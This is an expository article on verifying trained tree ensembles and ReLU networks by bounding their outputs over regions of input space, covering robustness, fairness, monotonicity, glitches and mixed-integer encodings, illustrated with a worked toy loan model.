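# Verifying trained models by optimisation over regions of their input space

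## What does it mean to verify a trained model by searching regions of its inputs?

Verifying a trained model means proving that a stated property holds for every input in a given domain, or finding an input that breaks it. The model's parameters are fixed after training, so a verifier can treat it as a fixed mathematical function. The property is a precise statement about that function's outputs, for example that a credit model never approves a loan for an applicant with an income under 40,000. The domain is often defined by a range of values for each feature. It usually contains too many inputs to test individually, so verifiers search it region by region. They compute a limit on what the model can output anywhere in a region, and if that limit rules out a violation, they dismiss the whole region.

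### Testing and verification

The usual way to test a model is to run it on examples held back from training and count the errors. A wrong output refutes the property being checked as conclusively as a verifier could, but finding none leaves open whether the property holds for untried inputs. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on this point: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, warn that a network can do well on a large sample and still fail in new situations.

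A model with a good test score can still violate properties that an engineer would expect it to have, as Kumar (2026) shows in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*. Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of liquefied ground toward a free face such as a river bank. Kumar trained a model to predict it from groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face, slope and strength of shaking, using 5,832 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The model was right 82.5% of the time on 1,459 held-out sites. Kumar then wrote down four such properties and passed them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula. The solver found a counterexample to each property within a second.

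One of the properties is that the model should not predict spreading at sites more than 2.5 km from a free face where the shaking stays below 0.35 g. But at 2.501 km and 0.33 g, the model put the probability of spreading at 54%. A test set drawn from the same data as the training set could hardly have exposed this fault, because only four training observations fall in that region, none of them with spreading.

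An engineer might dismiss that counterexample because it sits just inside the threshold, the model only narrowly predicts spreading, and Kumar chose the thresholds to suit Christchurch. Another is harder to dismiss. With groundwater at a depth of 5.65 m, the model gave a 91% probability of spreading, although Kumar's rule excludes spreading when groundwater is deeper than 5 m. Neither counterexample shows how common such sites are.

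The solver can also prove that a property holds. Kumar retrained the model with constraints that fix the direction in which three of the features can push the prediction, and the solver then proved that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk. The other three properties still failed, and accuracy dropped to 69.3%. The solver's results apply only within stated ranges of the four features, which cover 7,289 of the 7,291 sites.

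A model can classify most test points correctly and still misclassify inputs very close to them. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, trained models to detect collisions between two vehicles from six numbers describing their positions and motion. For each of 3,000 test samples, their tool, VoTE, checked whether changes of up to 5% in the inputs could produce a misclassification. The most accurate of their random forests, a type of model explained below, classified 94.5% of the test samples correctly, but its classification was correct throughout the surrounding region for only 29.6% of them. Deeper trees made the models more accurate but less robust.

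This kind of robustness is a local property, a claim about the inputs near one given input, whereas Kumar's properties are global and cover the whole domain. Robustness cannot simply be made global because, as Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani note, any classifier has a boundary between its classes, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together.

### Boxes and polytopes

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the input left or right, and the leaf at the end of the path holds the output value. Because each comparison involves only one feature, the inputs that reach a given leaf fill an axis-aligned box, a region with one interval per feature.

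A tree ensemble adds or averages the outputs of many decision trees. A random forest trains each tree on a random part of the data and averages their outputs. Gradient boosting trains the trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds their outputs. A verifier can treat the two almost the same way, since an average is a sum divided by the number of trees.

The region where one box from each tree overlaps is also a box. Every input in it reaches the same leaf in each tree, so the ensemble's output is constant there.

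A small invented loan model makes this concrete. It has two inputs, income from 0 to 100 (in thousands) and age from 18 to 80, and three trees:

- Tree 1 gives −3 if income is under 40, and 1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives 2 if age is under 30, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives 1 if income is under 60. From 60 upward it gives −2 if age is under 30, and 3 otherwise.

The lender grants a loan when the sum exceeds 2. The thresholds cut the domain into six boxes, with these sums:

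| Age | Income under 40 | Income 40 to under 60 | Income 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 and over | −3 | 1 | 3 |

These six numbers fully specify the model. A 25-year-old applicant with an income of 50 scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and gets the loan, but the same applicant with an income of 70 scores 1 and is refused. A handful of test cases can easily miss an oddity like this.

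The three trees have two, two and three leaves, which gives twelve ways to choose one leaf from each tree. Only six of these combinations can occur, because the others require contradictory values, such as an income both under 40 and over 60. A combination that some input reaches is called an output configuration. *OC-space*, a 2026 conference paper, recasts many kinds of verification task as searches through the set of these configurations. The set can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble, but the paper reports that listing all of it is often feasible in practice.

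Neural networks divide their inputs differently. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the unit outputs zero if the result is negative, in which case it is off. Otherwise it is on and outputs the result unchanged. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the whole network computes a single linear function of the inputs, because a sequence of weighted sums is equivalent to one weighted sum.

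For a given pattern of on and off units, each unit adds one linear inequality that the inputs must satisfy. The inputs that satisfy all of them form a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a box. For example, a unit that computes max(0, income − 2 × age) is off for a 40-year-old with an income of 70 and on for one with an income of 90. The border between off and on is the sloped line where income is twice age. A tree that compares one feature at a time can only approximate this line with a staircase of small boxes.

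The work needed to check a region depends on the model. A tree ensemble gives the same output for every input in a box, so one evaluation is enough. A ReLU network's output is linear within each polytope, so over a bounded polytope it reaches its maximum at a corner, which linear programming, a standard technique, can find quickly. The difficulty in both cases is the number of regions. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani count up to 2^(d·B) combinations of paths for B trees of depth d, before discarding impossible ones. For 25 trees of depth 20, that is 2^500.

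### How bounds decide a property

A verifier searches for a violation by maximising or minimising a number that measures it, called the objective, over inputs that meet a set of conditions, called constraints. For example, if the property is that no applicant under 30 gets a loan, the constraint is that age is under 30. The objective can be the model's sum minus 2, a violation score that is positive exactly when the lender grants the loan.

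Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) stated this formulation for tree ensembles in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*. It turns questions about robustness and fairness, among others, into constrained maximisation problems. Bunel and colleagues had already used global optimisation for neural networks, reducing verification to finding a global minimum and checking its sign.

The verifier rarely needs the exact maximum. It can close in on it from two sides. An upper bound is a value proven to lie at or above the true maximum, and a lower bound is one proven to lie at or below it. Lower bounds are easy to come by, because the score of any permitted input is one. Upper bounds take an argument that covers all the inputs at once. Together they lead to one of three verdicts:

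- If the upper bound on the violation score is below zero, no input can violate the property, and the verifier has proven it.
- If some permitted input scores above zero, that input is a counterexample, and the property is false.
- Otherwise the question remains undecided until the bounds improve.

(A score of exactly zero needs care. In the loan model a sum of exactly 2 means a refusal, so an upper bound of zero would also do as a proof.)

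The simplest upper bound for a tree ensemble is the sum of each tree's highest leaf value. Consider the property that no applicant with an income under 40 gets a loan. For these incomes, tree 1 gives −3, tree 2 gives at most 2 and tree 3 gives 1. The sum is therefore at most 0 and the violation score at most −2, which proves the property without checking any individual applicant. The property that nobody under 30 gets a loan is false because the 25-year-old with an income of 50 has a violation score of 2.

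Now suppose the lender wants to verify that no applicant's sum ever exceeds 5. The trees' largest leaf values over the whole domain are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so the upper bound on the violation score is 1. The highest sum in the table is 4, which gives a lower bound of −1. The property is true, but these bounds leave it undecided because one is above zero and the other is below. No applicant can reach a sum of 6, because tree 2 gives its 2 only to applicants under 30 and tree 3 gives its 3 only to applicants of 30 and over.

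Splitting the domain at age 30 rules out the combination of leaves that no single applicant can reach. For applicants under 30, the best reachable leaves are 1, 2 and 1, which gives a bound of 4. For the rest, they are 1, −1 and 3, which gives a bound of 3. Both bounds are below 5, so the property is proven. Veritas, the algorithm of Devos and colleagues, tightens its bounds by fixing one leaf after another, while branch and bound tightens bounds for neural networks by splitting regions.

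Reading the table directly is simpler for a model with six boxes, but a model with a hundred trees has no such table. The crude bound is useful there because computing it requires looking at each leaf only once. When VoTE checks that outputs stay within a stated range, it tries this bound first and enumerates combinations of leaves only if the bound is inconclusive.

In their discussion of fairness in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) use "auditing" to mean searching for an input, or a pair of inputs, that violates the requirement as strongly as possible, and "verification" to mean proving that none exists. A search that maintains upper and lower bounds does both at once, and "verification" in the wider sense covers either result.

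### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if it settles every query, given enough time and memory. The sum of best leaves is sound because an overestimate can only make the verifier miss a proof. It is not complete, as the phantom 6 showed. Neural network verifiers that rely on approximate bounds have the same weakness. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining neural network predictions, describes how loose bounds lead to a "don't know" even when the claim is true.

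Definitions of completeness vary. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. By that definition, a program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, because a true property has no counterexamples. A tester who treats a clean test run as a proof is doing much the same thing. Completeness in this sense is easy to achieve, and a "true" result proves the property only if the verifier is also sound.

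A verifier is also sound only with respect to the function it analyses. Proofs usually assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 evaluates to 0 in single precision, a common 32-bit number format, and to 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build neural networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tried gave wrong results on these networks.

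A verifier can closely copy the deployed computation of a tree ensemble, because the arithmetic is mostly comparison and addition. VoTE uses the same 32-bit numbers as the software that trained the models, and adds up the trees' outputs before dividing. Kumar rounded all thresholds and input features to 32 bits and ran every counterexample through the actual model to confirm that the outputs agreed. Kumar also had to add back a constant that the training software stores apart from the trees, because without it every sum in the solver would have been off by the same amount.

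## How is a property turned into an objective and constraints?

The loan properties discussed so far concern one applicant and one model. Fairness compares two applicants, and a lender about to replace a model may want to compare two models. The general problem that Devos and colleagues pose covers all of these:

maximise T₂(x₂) − T₁(x₁) over all pairs of inputs x₁ and x₂ that satisfy C(x₁, x₂).

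T₁ and T₂ are models that return their raw output. For the loan model, this is the sum before the lender compares it with the cut-off of 2. In many uses T₁ and T₂ are the same model, written T below. C is the constraint, which each pair of inputs either meets or fails.

Properties of a single input fit the formula if T₁ is a trivial model that outputs 0 for every input. The choice of x₁ then makes no difference, and the problem becomes maximising T(x) subject to C(x). If T₂ is the trivial model instead, the objective is −T₁(x₁), so maximising it minimises T₁.

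Here are four properties of the loan model in this form:

| Property | Constraint | Objective to maximise | The property fails if the maximum is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes never turn a refusal into a loan | each feature of x is less than δ from the refused applicant's | T(x) | above 2 |
| A higher income never lowers the sum | same age, x₂ has the lower income | T(x₂) − T(x₁) | above 0 |
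| Age alone moves the sum by at most m | same income | T(x₂) − T(x₁) | above m |
| A new model stays within m of the old one | x₁ = x₂ | new sum minus old sum, then the reverse | above m |

### Robustness and the smallest change

A 25-year-old with an income of 35 has a sum of 0, so the lender refuses the loan. To check how stable that refusal is, we set δ = 5 and maximise the sum over applicants whose age and income each differ by less than 5 from these values. These applicants all have incomes below 40 and ages below 30, and their sums are all 0, so no change under 5 in either feature alters the decision. With δ = 6, the region includes a 25-year-old with an income of 40, who has a sum of 4 and gets the loan.

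The figure of 5 depends on the units. With these units, a change of one year in age counts the same as a change of one thousand in income, and whoever states the property has to decide whether that makes sense.

A classifier with several classes has one output per class and misclassifies an input when a wrong class has a higher output than the right one. Devos and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, with a separate ensemble for each digit. To check whether a slightly altered 5 could be mistaken for a 4, they maximised the 4 ensemble's output minus the 5 ensemble's output. Both ensembles receive the same altered picture, so this is the general formula with two models and x₁ = x₂.

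The smallest change that flips a decision is often the more useful number. Finding it means minimising the distance under the condition that the decision flips. The general formula can't express that condition, because C applies to the inputs and not to the model's outputs. Devos and colleagues instead repeat the robustness check with different values of δ, following a binary search from earlier work. This works because a larger region contains every smaller one, so a flip that is possible at one δ is possible at every larger δ. For the 25-year-old, δ = 8 allows a flip, 4 does not, 6 does and 5 does not, and further halving closes in on 5. In the digit experiment, the search started at 20 and took ten steps.

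Each step uses an upper bound on the objective. A loose bound can stay above the cut-off even when the region contains no flip, and the search then has to shrink the region because it cannot rule one out. The decision is therefore certainly safe within the final δ, but the true limit may be larger. Only a counterexample just beyond δ shows that δ is exact. This was practical for the digits because pixel values are whole numbers. Once a proof for one δ and a counterexample for another had a single whole number between them, that number was the smallest change that flipped the decision.

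Vidal and Ferry describe a more direct route, used mainly to explain decisions to the people they affect. The formulation they highlight minimises the squared distance from the original input, with a weight for each feature, subject to the desired class getting the highest score. It also includes constraints that keep the altered input plausible and the change within the person's power. The loan model shows why these constraints matter. A 35-year-old with an income of 50 has a sum of 1 and would get the loan with an income of 60, a change of 10. But becoming slightly younger than 30 is a change of just over 5, so a search without these constraints would return that instead.

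### Comparing two applicants

The loan model violates monotonicity, the second property in the table. Among 25-year-olds, the sum falls from 4 at an income of 50 to 1 at an income of 70, and this drop of 3 is the maximum. Kumar proved a property of this type, namely that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk of lateral spreading.

The search for the most influential attribute uses the same objective, but lets the two people differ in any one attribute. Devos and colleagues give the example of an insurer that estimates health scores and wants to know which attribute most affects the scores of middle-aged women. The constraint is that both people are middle-aged women who differ in only one attribute. If the largest gap comes from a protected attribute, the insurer may want to take precautions. In the loan model, changing only income can move the sum by 6, from −3 to 3 for applicants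 aged 30 and over, while changing only age can move it by at most 3.

An attribute's place in this ranking depends on a single extreme pair of applicants, however rare such applicants are. An attribute that slightly changes every applicant's score can therefore rank below one that greatly changes the scores of very few. Measuring average effects over a population requires different methods.

Devos and colleagues also ran a one-input version of the search on a model that predicts the number of views of a YouTube video from the words in its title and description. They fixed a few words and let Veritas add up to a set number of others. Starting from "epic" and "challenge", adding "album", "video" and "remix" raised the prediction nearly 100,000-fold. Those three words probably wouldn't have that effect on a real video, but the search looks only at the model's predictions, which can be unrealistic.

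### Choosing the objective for fairness

Individual fairness here means that two people who differ only in protected attributes get the same decision. If age is the protected attribute in the loan model, the constraint is that both applicants have the same income, and the obvious objective is the gap between their sums. The table below compares this objective with an alternative. In each row, x₂ is the applicant with the higher sum.

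| Income | Sum under 30 | Sum at 30 and over | Who gets a loan | Gap | min(T(x₂) − 2, 2 − T(x₁)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0 | −3 | nobody | 3 | −2 |
| 40 to under 60 | 4 | 1 | only those under 30 | 3 | 1 |
| 60 and over | 1 | 3 | only those of 30 and over | 2 | 1 |

The largest gap is 3, which occurs at incomes of 20 and 50. A search that maximises the gap may return the two applicants with an income of 20, both of whom the lender refuses, and miss the pair with an income of 50, for whom age changes the decision. At incomes of 60 and over, the gap is smaller but age still changes the decision. A small maximum gap would not prove the model fair either, since sums of 1.9 and 2.1 lead to different decisions.

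The objective in the last column measures the flip. It is the smaller of how far x₂ lies above the cut-off and how far x₁ lies below it. The result is positive only if both are positive, so that one applicant gets the loan and the other does not. (A sum of exactly 2 would again need separate handling, but no applicant reaches it.) The maximum is 1, and each of the two flips reaches it.

This objective is not a difference between two outputs, so the general formula does not cover it. A verifier can still bound the objective from above over any region of pairs by substituting an upper bound for T(x₂) and a lower bound for T(x₁). For incomes under 40, no sum exceeds 0, so the objective is at most −2 and the verifier can dismiss all of these pairs at once.

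The gap is the better choice when the output itself has consequences. If the lender used the sum to set an interest rate, a gap of 3 between two otherwise identical people would matter even if both their sums were on the same side of 2.

### Comparing two models

Suppose the lender wants to simplify the loan model by dropping tree 3 while keeping the cut-off at 2. For any applicant, the full model's sum minus the shortened model's sum is the output of tree 3, which ranges from −2 to 3. The maximum of 3 occurs for applicants of 30 and over with an income of at least 60. The full model approves them, but the shortened model rejects them with a sum of 0. Subtracting the full model's sum from the shortened model's instead gives a maximum of 2, for applicants under 30 in the same income range, whom only the shortened model approves. For all other applicants, the sums differ by 1 and the decisions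 agree.

Vidal and Ferry discuss this comparison in connection with surrogates, simple models that stand in for complicated ones so that people can follow them. Developers usually check a surrogate on a finite set of inputs, but a faithful surrogate has to agree with the original on every input. Some algorithms achieve this for tree ensembles by compiling the whole ensemble into a single equivalent tree. It is easy to check that two single trees agree by comparing their leaves, but deciding whether a tree agrees with an ensemble is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. A developer can also require agreement only on plausible inputs or within a chosen region.

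### Glitches

Checks for monotonicity and robustness can both flag reasonable behaviour, because some quantities should rise and then fall, and any classifier changes its decision somewhere. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower property. Its example is a university's model that rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

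The definition uses three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ in only one feature, with x between the other two. They form a glitch if the model's output at x is higher than at both of the others, or lower than at both. The magnitude of the glitch is

min(|T(x) − T(x⁻)|, |T(x) − T(x⁺)|) ÷ distance from x⁻ to x⁺.

The loan model has a glitch in income for applicants under 30. At incomes of 39, 50 and 60, their sums are 0, 4 and 1. The smaller of the two jumps is 3 and the distance between the lowest and highest incomes is 21, so the magnitude is 3/21, or about 0.14. Raising the lowest income towards 40 brings the magnitude close to 0.15. Applicants aged 30 and over have no glitch in income, because their sums only rise with it.

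A search for glitches needs three copies of the input, whereas the general formula has two. The search's objective is also a ratio, which standard solvers handle badly. Fixing a threshold α replaces the ratio with the condition that the smaller jump is at least α times the distance, which a solver can check directly.

If a model's output never changes by more than L per unit of input, no glitch can have a magnitude above L/2, because x is at most half the total distance from one of its neighbours. This bound does not apply to a tree ensemble, because its output jumps at each threshold and so no finite L exists.

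To test whether glitches identify real faults better than robustness violations do, Chandra and colleagues searched for both near sampled test points. They called a robustness violation "anticipated" if training examples with different labels lay in the same neighbourhood, because the model's output could then be expected to change there. In one model, 2,341 of 2,352 robustness violations were anticipated, and the search found no glitches. This supports their argument that robustness checks raise many false alarms. But in another model, 333 violations were not anticipated and the search again found no glitches, so checking only for glitches, the narrower property, can miss most apparent faults.

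The clearest example is a model that predicts whether a breast lump is malignant. More concave points on the outlines of the cells usually indicate a higher risk, but within a tiny range of concave-point values, the predicted risk dropped sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly, but they judged only this case, so it is unknown how many of the other glitches a specialist would call mistakes.

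### "And", "or" and "for all"

Many requirements combine several conditions. For example, *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) lets developers write a property as an assumption about the inputs and an assertion about the outputs. For individual fairness, the assumption is that two inputs differ only in the sensitive feature, and the assertion is that the model gives both the same prediction. In an optimisation problem, the assumption becomes the constraint and the assertion has to be expressed as a number.

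Bunel and colleagues show how to do this for neural networks. If the assertion is that a weighted sum of the outputs is at least b, they add a final unit that computes the weighted sum minus b. Its value is the margin by which an input meets the assertion, and a negative margin is a violation. (The margin is the violation score with its sign reversed, so the search now minimises.) Suppose two assertions have margins p and q:

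- "Both hold" has the margin min(p, q), because the weaker one decides.
- "At least one holds" has the margin max(p, q), because one is enough.
- "For all inputs" becomes a search for the input with the smallest margin.

ReLU units can compute these expressions, since max(p, q) = q + max(p − q, 0). The extended network is therefore the same type as the original, and it outputs a single number whose sign shows whether the property holds. Bunel and colleagues point out that this rewriting does not make the problem easier to solve.

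"If … then" statements about outputs can also be written as a margin. One of the properties that Sharma and colleagues test is that a model which labels something a dog also labels it an animal. This holds if the model either does not label it a dog or does label it an animal. If the model assigns a label whenever its score exceeds 0.5, and d and a are the scores for "dog" and "animal", the margin is max(0.5 − d, a − 0.5). It is negative only when d is above 0.5 and a is below 0.5, meaning that the model labels the input a dog but not an animal.

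A verifier can check the parts of an "and" in separate searches, but it must check the parts of an "or" together in one search. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural networks score five possible advisories, and the highest score marks the worst one. If an intruding aircraft is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" must never have the highest score. At least one of the four turning advisories must therefore score higher, and the margin is the highest of their scores minus the score of "clear of conflict". If the verifier searched separately for each turn, all four searches could report a failure even when the property is true, because each could find an input where its turn scores lower than "clear of conflict" but another turn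 scores higher.

Flinkow and colleagues use such translations to train networks. During training, a gradient-based search looks for the worst input in a region, and the training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce the violation there. In one experiment with pictures of digits, the property is that changing each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves no output by more than 0.05. After ordinary training, 85.64% of randomly altered pictures met this condition. Only 0.49% of pictures altered by the gradient-based search did, so random sampling is a poor way to check a property that must hold for every input in a region.

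The choice of numbers also affected training. DL2, a translation designed for neural networks, produces a penalty that is zero whenever an input meets the condition. Training with it raised the 0.49% to 92.38%, while accuracy on the digits fell from 99.30% to 96.96%. A translation based on fuzzy logic, where statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1, reached a similar 92.18%, but accuracy fell to 86.27%. Two objectives that agree on which inputs are violations are interchangeable in a proof, but training with them can produce quite different models. None of these percentages proves that a model has the property, because a gradient-based search can miss violations, and Flinkow and colleagues say that methods of this kind give almost no formal guarantees.

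### Constraints that do not fit in a box

The framework of Flinkow and colleagues accepts only assumptions that set constant lower and upper limits for each feature, so the allowed inputs form a box. This was too restrictive for their own case study, a small gliding drone that should descend along a sloping line. Whether the drone is "far above the line" depends on both its height and its horizontal position, so the limit on one feature changes with the value of the other, and no single box describes that set of inputs.

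Suppose the claim about the loan model is that the sum never falls below 0 for applicants whose income is at least twice their age. A verifier can check the smallest box that contains these applicants, which covers ages 18 to 50 and incomes 36 to 100. If the claim held throughout the box, it would hold for all of them. It does not, because the box also contains a 45-year-old with an income of 38, whose sum is −3 but who does not meet the income condition.

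Splitting at age 30 gives two boxes, which are enough to prove the claim although neither has a sloping side. Applicants aged 30 and over who meet the condition have incomes of at least 60, so their box shrinks and every sum in it is 3. The lowest sum in the box for younger applicants is 0.

Devos and colleagues build such conditions into the search. Their algorithm discards a region as soon as no input in it can satisfy the constraint. This test is hard for some constraints but simple for many. In the YouTube example, it only requires counting the added words. Devos and colleagues also analysed a football model that has a separate yes-or-no feature for each type of action, such as a pass or a shot. The constraint requires exactly one of these features to be "yes", since otherwise the search could propose an action that is both a pass and a shot.

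### Optimisation or a yes-or-no query?

A constraint solver, such as the SMT solver that Kumar used, does not need an objective. To check a property, Sharma and colleagues use the solver Z3 to search for inputs that meet the assumption and violate the assertion. Their tool treats the model under test as a black box, so it runs the query on a decision tree or neural network trained to imitate that model. It then tries each counterexample on the original model. If Z3 shows that no such input exists, this proves the property only for the imitation, which is why they call their method testing.

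A method for either kind of problem can also solve the other. A solver that answers yes-or-no questions can narrow down a maximum by checking whether any input gives a value above 1, then 2, then 1.5, and so on. An optimiser can answer a yes-or-no question without finding the optimum. Bunel and colleagues do this by starting the search as if it had already found an input with a margin of 0. The search then discards every region where the margin cannot fall below 0, and stops at the first input with a negative margin.

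When a property holds, the optimum gives the margin by which it holds. Bunel and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs between −2 and 2 and output −|x₁ + x₂|. The property to verify is that the output stays above −5. A solver would only confirm this, whereas minimising the output gives −4, so the property holds with a margin of 1. A large enough margin also allows for small differences between the function the verifier analysed and the rounded arithmetic of the deployed model.

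When a property is false, the optimum shows how severe a violation can get. Audits in Vidal and Ferry's sense search for this worst case, usually with heuristic methods because modern models are so large. A plain solver query returns any counterexample, which may be marginal, like the site where Kumar's model predicted a 54% probability of lateral spreading. Maximising that probability would instead have found the site with the worst violation.

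Bunel and colleagues also found a practical advantage to minimising the margin. They encoded 500 collision-detection queries in several ways for a general-purpose solver. With the encodings that only checked whether the margin could be zero or less, the solver sometimes stopped at false counterexamples with a value of exactly zero, because of the large constants in the encoding. It answered every query correctly when it minimised the margin instead. Running each counterexample through the real network would also have exposed the false ones, but would not have settled those queries.

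In other cases the size of the optimum is not informative. If a model returns only "yes" or "no", two predictions either agree or differ, so there is no margin to maximise. Even with a numerical output, the scale may be arbitrary. Multiplying every leaf value and the cut-off of the loan model by ten changes no decision, but it makes every margin ten times as large. A margin in the output also does not directly measure how much an applicant's inputs would have to change to alter the decision. The refused 25-year-old scores 2 below the cut-off, but an applicant who needed an extra income of 50 to be accepted could have the same score.

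Finding the optimum can also take much longer. Chandra and colleagues searched fifteen models, first for any glitch with a magnitude above 0.001 and then for the largest glitch. For one model, the first search took 0.57 seconds and the second took 540. The second search reached the 5,000-second limit for five models, and the first did for only one. But the first search is not very informative, because its threshold is low and it doesn't show how large the glitches are. They had scaled all features to run from 0 to 1, so even a bump of 0.001 in the output across a feature's entire range meets the threshold. The largest glitches they found had magnitudes from 0.001 to 2.66.

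They also compared two solvers on the same yes-or-no question, whether a given feature has a glitch above 0.001. Gurobi, a program built for optimisation, answered it for most features of every model. Z3, an SMT solver, ran out of time on every feature of ten of the fifteen models. The objective cannot explain the difference, since neither program had anything to maximise. But an SMT solver took less than a second for each of Kumar's queries on a model with four features.

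## How does the search work in tree ensembles?

An optimiser such as Gurobi, which Chandra and colleagues used to look for glitches, works on variables linked by equations and inequalities, so using one to verify a tree ensemble requires translating the trees into that form. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) gives a translation for finding the smallest change to an input that flips a decision. Two later methods, Merge and Veritas, work directly with the leaves and their boxes instead of using a general-purpose solver. The loan model is small enough to work through all three methods by hand. The table below names its seven leaves.

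| Tree | Leaf | Applicants who reach it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ | income under 40 | −3 |
| 1 | a₂ | income 40 and over | 1 |
| 2 | b₁ | age under 30 | 2 |
| 2 | b₂ | age 30 and over | −1 |
| 3 | c₁ | income under 60 | 1 |
| 3 | c₂ | income 60 and over, age under 30 | −2 |
| 3 | c₃ | income 60 and over, age 30 and over | 3 |

### Trees as a mixed-integer program

A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. In a mixed-integer linear program, some of the variables must also be whole numbers. For each distinct comparison in the ensemble, Kantchelian and colleagues use a variable that is 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if it is false. The loan model needs three such variables: p₄₀ for "income under 40", p₆₀ for "income under 60" and q for "age under 30". Trees 2 and 3 both test whether age is under 30, so they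 share q. Shared variables like this link the separate trees in the program.

Each leaf also has a variable, which is 1 if the applicant reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. Using the leaf names for these variables, the constraints are:

- p₄₀ ≤ p₆₀, because an income under 40 is also under 60
- a₁ = p₄₀ and a₂ = 1 − p₄₀
- b₁ = q and b₂ = 1 − q
- c₁ = p₆₀ and c₂ + c₃ = 1 − p₆₀
- c₂ ≤ q and c₃ ≤ 1 − q

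The last line has inequalities because applicants with an income under 60 never reach the age test in tree 3. For them, c₂ and c₃ are both 0 whatever their age.

The model's sum is now a linear expression, −3a₁ + a₂ + 2b₁ − b₂ + c₁ − 2c₂ + 3c₃, so the program can include a condition on the output, which the general formula of Devos and colleagues cannot. For the refused 25-year-old with an income of 35, the condition is that the sum is at least 3, which is the same as exceeding 2 because all sums in the loan model are whole numbers. The program then minimises the distance from the original applicant without a binary search over δ.

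The distance also has to be linear. Within each range of incomes, only the value nearest to 35 matters, so the change in income is 0 for incomes under 40, 5 for 40 to under 60, and 25 for 60 and over. The expression 25 − 5p₄₀ − 20p₆₀ gives these three values. For age, the change is 5 − 5q. To minimise the larger of the two changes, the program minimises a variable d that must be at least as large as each expression. Other distances only require a different objective. For example, adding the two expressions gives the total change, and (1 − p₄₀) + (1 − q) counts how many features change.

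A range that excludes its end point may have no value nearest to the original input. For example, if a 35-year-old has to become younger than 30, there is no nearest permitted age. Kantchelian and colleagues add a margin of 0.0001 in such cases.

A solver usually starts by dropping the requirement that variables be whole numbers. The relaxed problem is much easier, and because it allows more solutions, its minimum cannot lie above the true one. In the example, the relaxed minimum is 3.75. It comes from setting p₄₀ to ¼, as if a quarter of the applicant still had an income under 40. The solver then splits the problem on that variable:

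- With p₄₀ = 1, the sum is at most 0, so the decision cannot flip and the solver discards this half.
- With p₄₀ = 0, the smallest distance is 5, which a 25-year-old with an income of 40 achieves.

The answer is therefore 5, the value that the binary search approached. Kantchelian and colleagues let the leaf variables take any value between 0 and 1, because each leaf variable must be 0 or 1 once the comparison variables are whole numbers. This leaves the solver with fewer variables to split on.

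We can also find the largest possible sum by maximising it under the same constraints. Adding up the best leaf of each tree gives an upper bound of 6, but the relaxed program gives 4, which is the true maximum. Since b₁ = q and c₃ ≤ 1 − q, we have b₁ + c₃ ≤ 1, so even a fractional solution cannot include both the 2 from tree 2 and the 3 from tree 3 in full.

Because the exact program can take a long time on difficult models, Kantchelian and colleagues also describe a greedy method. At each step, it changes the single feature that raises the sum the most, and it stops when the decision flips. To find that feature, the method searches every tree for the leaves the input could reach if any one feature changed, and abandons a branch as soon as reaching it would require changing two. The changed input is a real counterexample, but a smaller change may exist, and the method can't prove that a decision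 is stable.

The exact encoding is still in use. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) compares training methods partly by how long it takes to verify the resulting models with a mixed-integer program.

### A graph of overlapping boxes

A single tree requires no search. To find the smallest change that flips its decision, we can compute the distance from the input to the box of each leaf with a different label and take the smallest. An ensemble's decision depends on a combination of leaves, and most of the difficulty is in determining which combinations can occur.

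In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) represent this information as a graph. Each leaf is a vertex, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Boxes from the same tree never overlap, so every edge joins leaves of different trees. The loan model has 16 pairs of leaves from different trees, and 12 of them have an edge. The missing edges are a₁–c₂ and a₁–c₃, which require contradictory incomes, and b₁–c₃ and b₂–c₂, which require contradictory ages.

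A clique is a set of vertices in which every two are joined by an edge. In this graph, a clique with one leaf from each tree is an output configuration. This is not obvious, because an edge only guarantees that two leaves share some input, whereas an output configuration needs one input that reaches all of its leaves. For other shapes, overlap between every pair does not guarantee a point common to all. The three sides of a triangle meet in pairs, but no point lies on all three.

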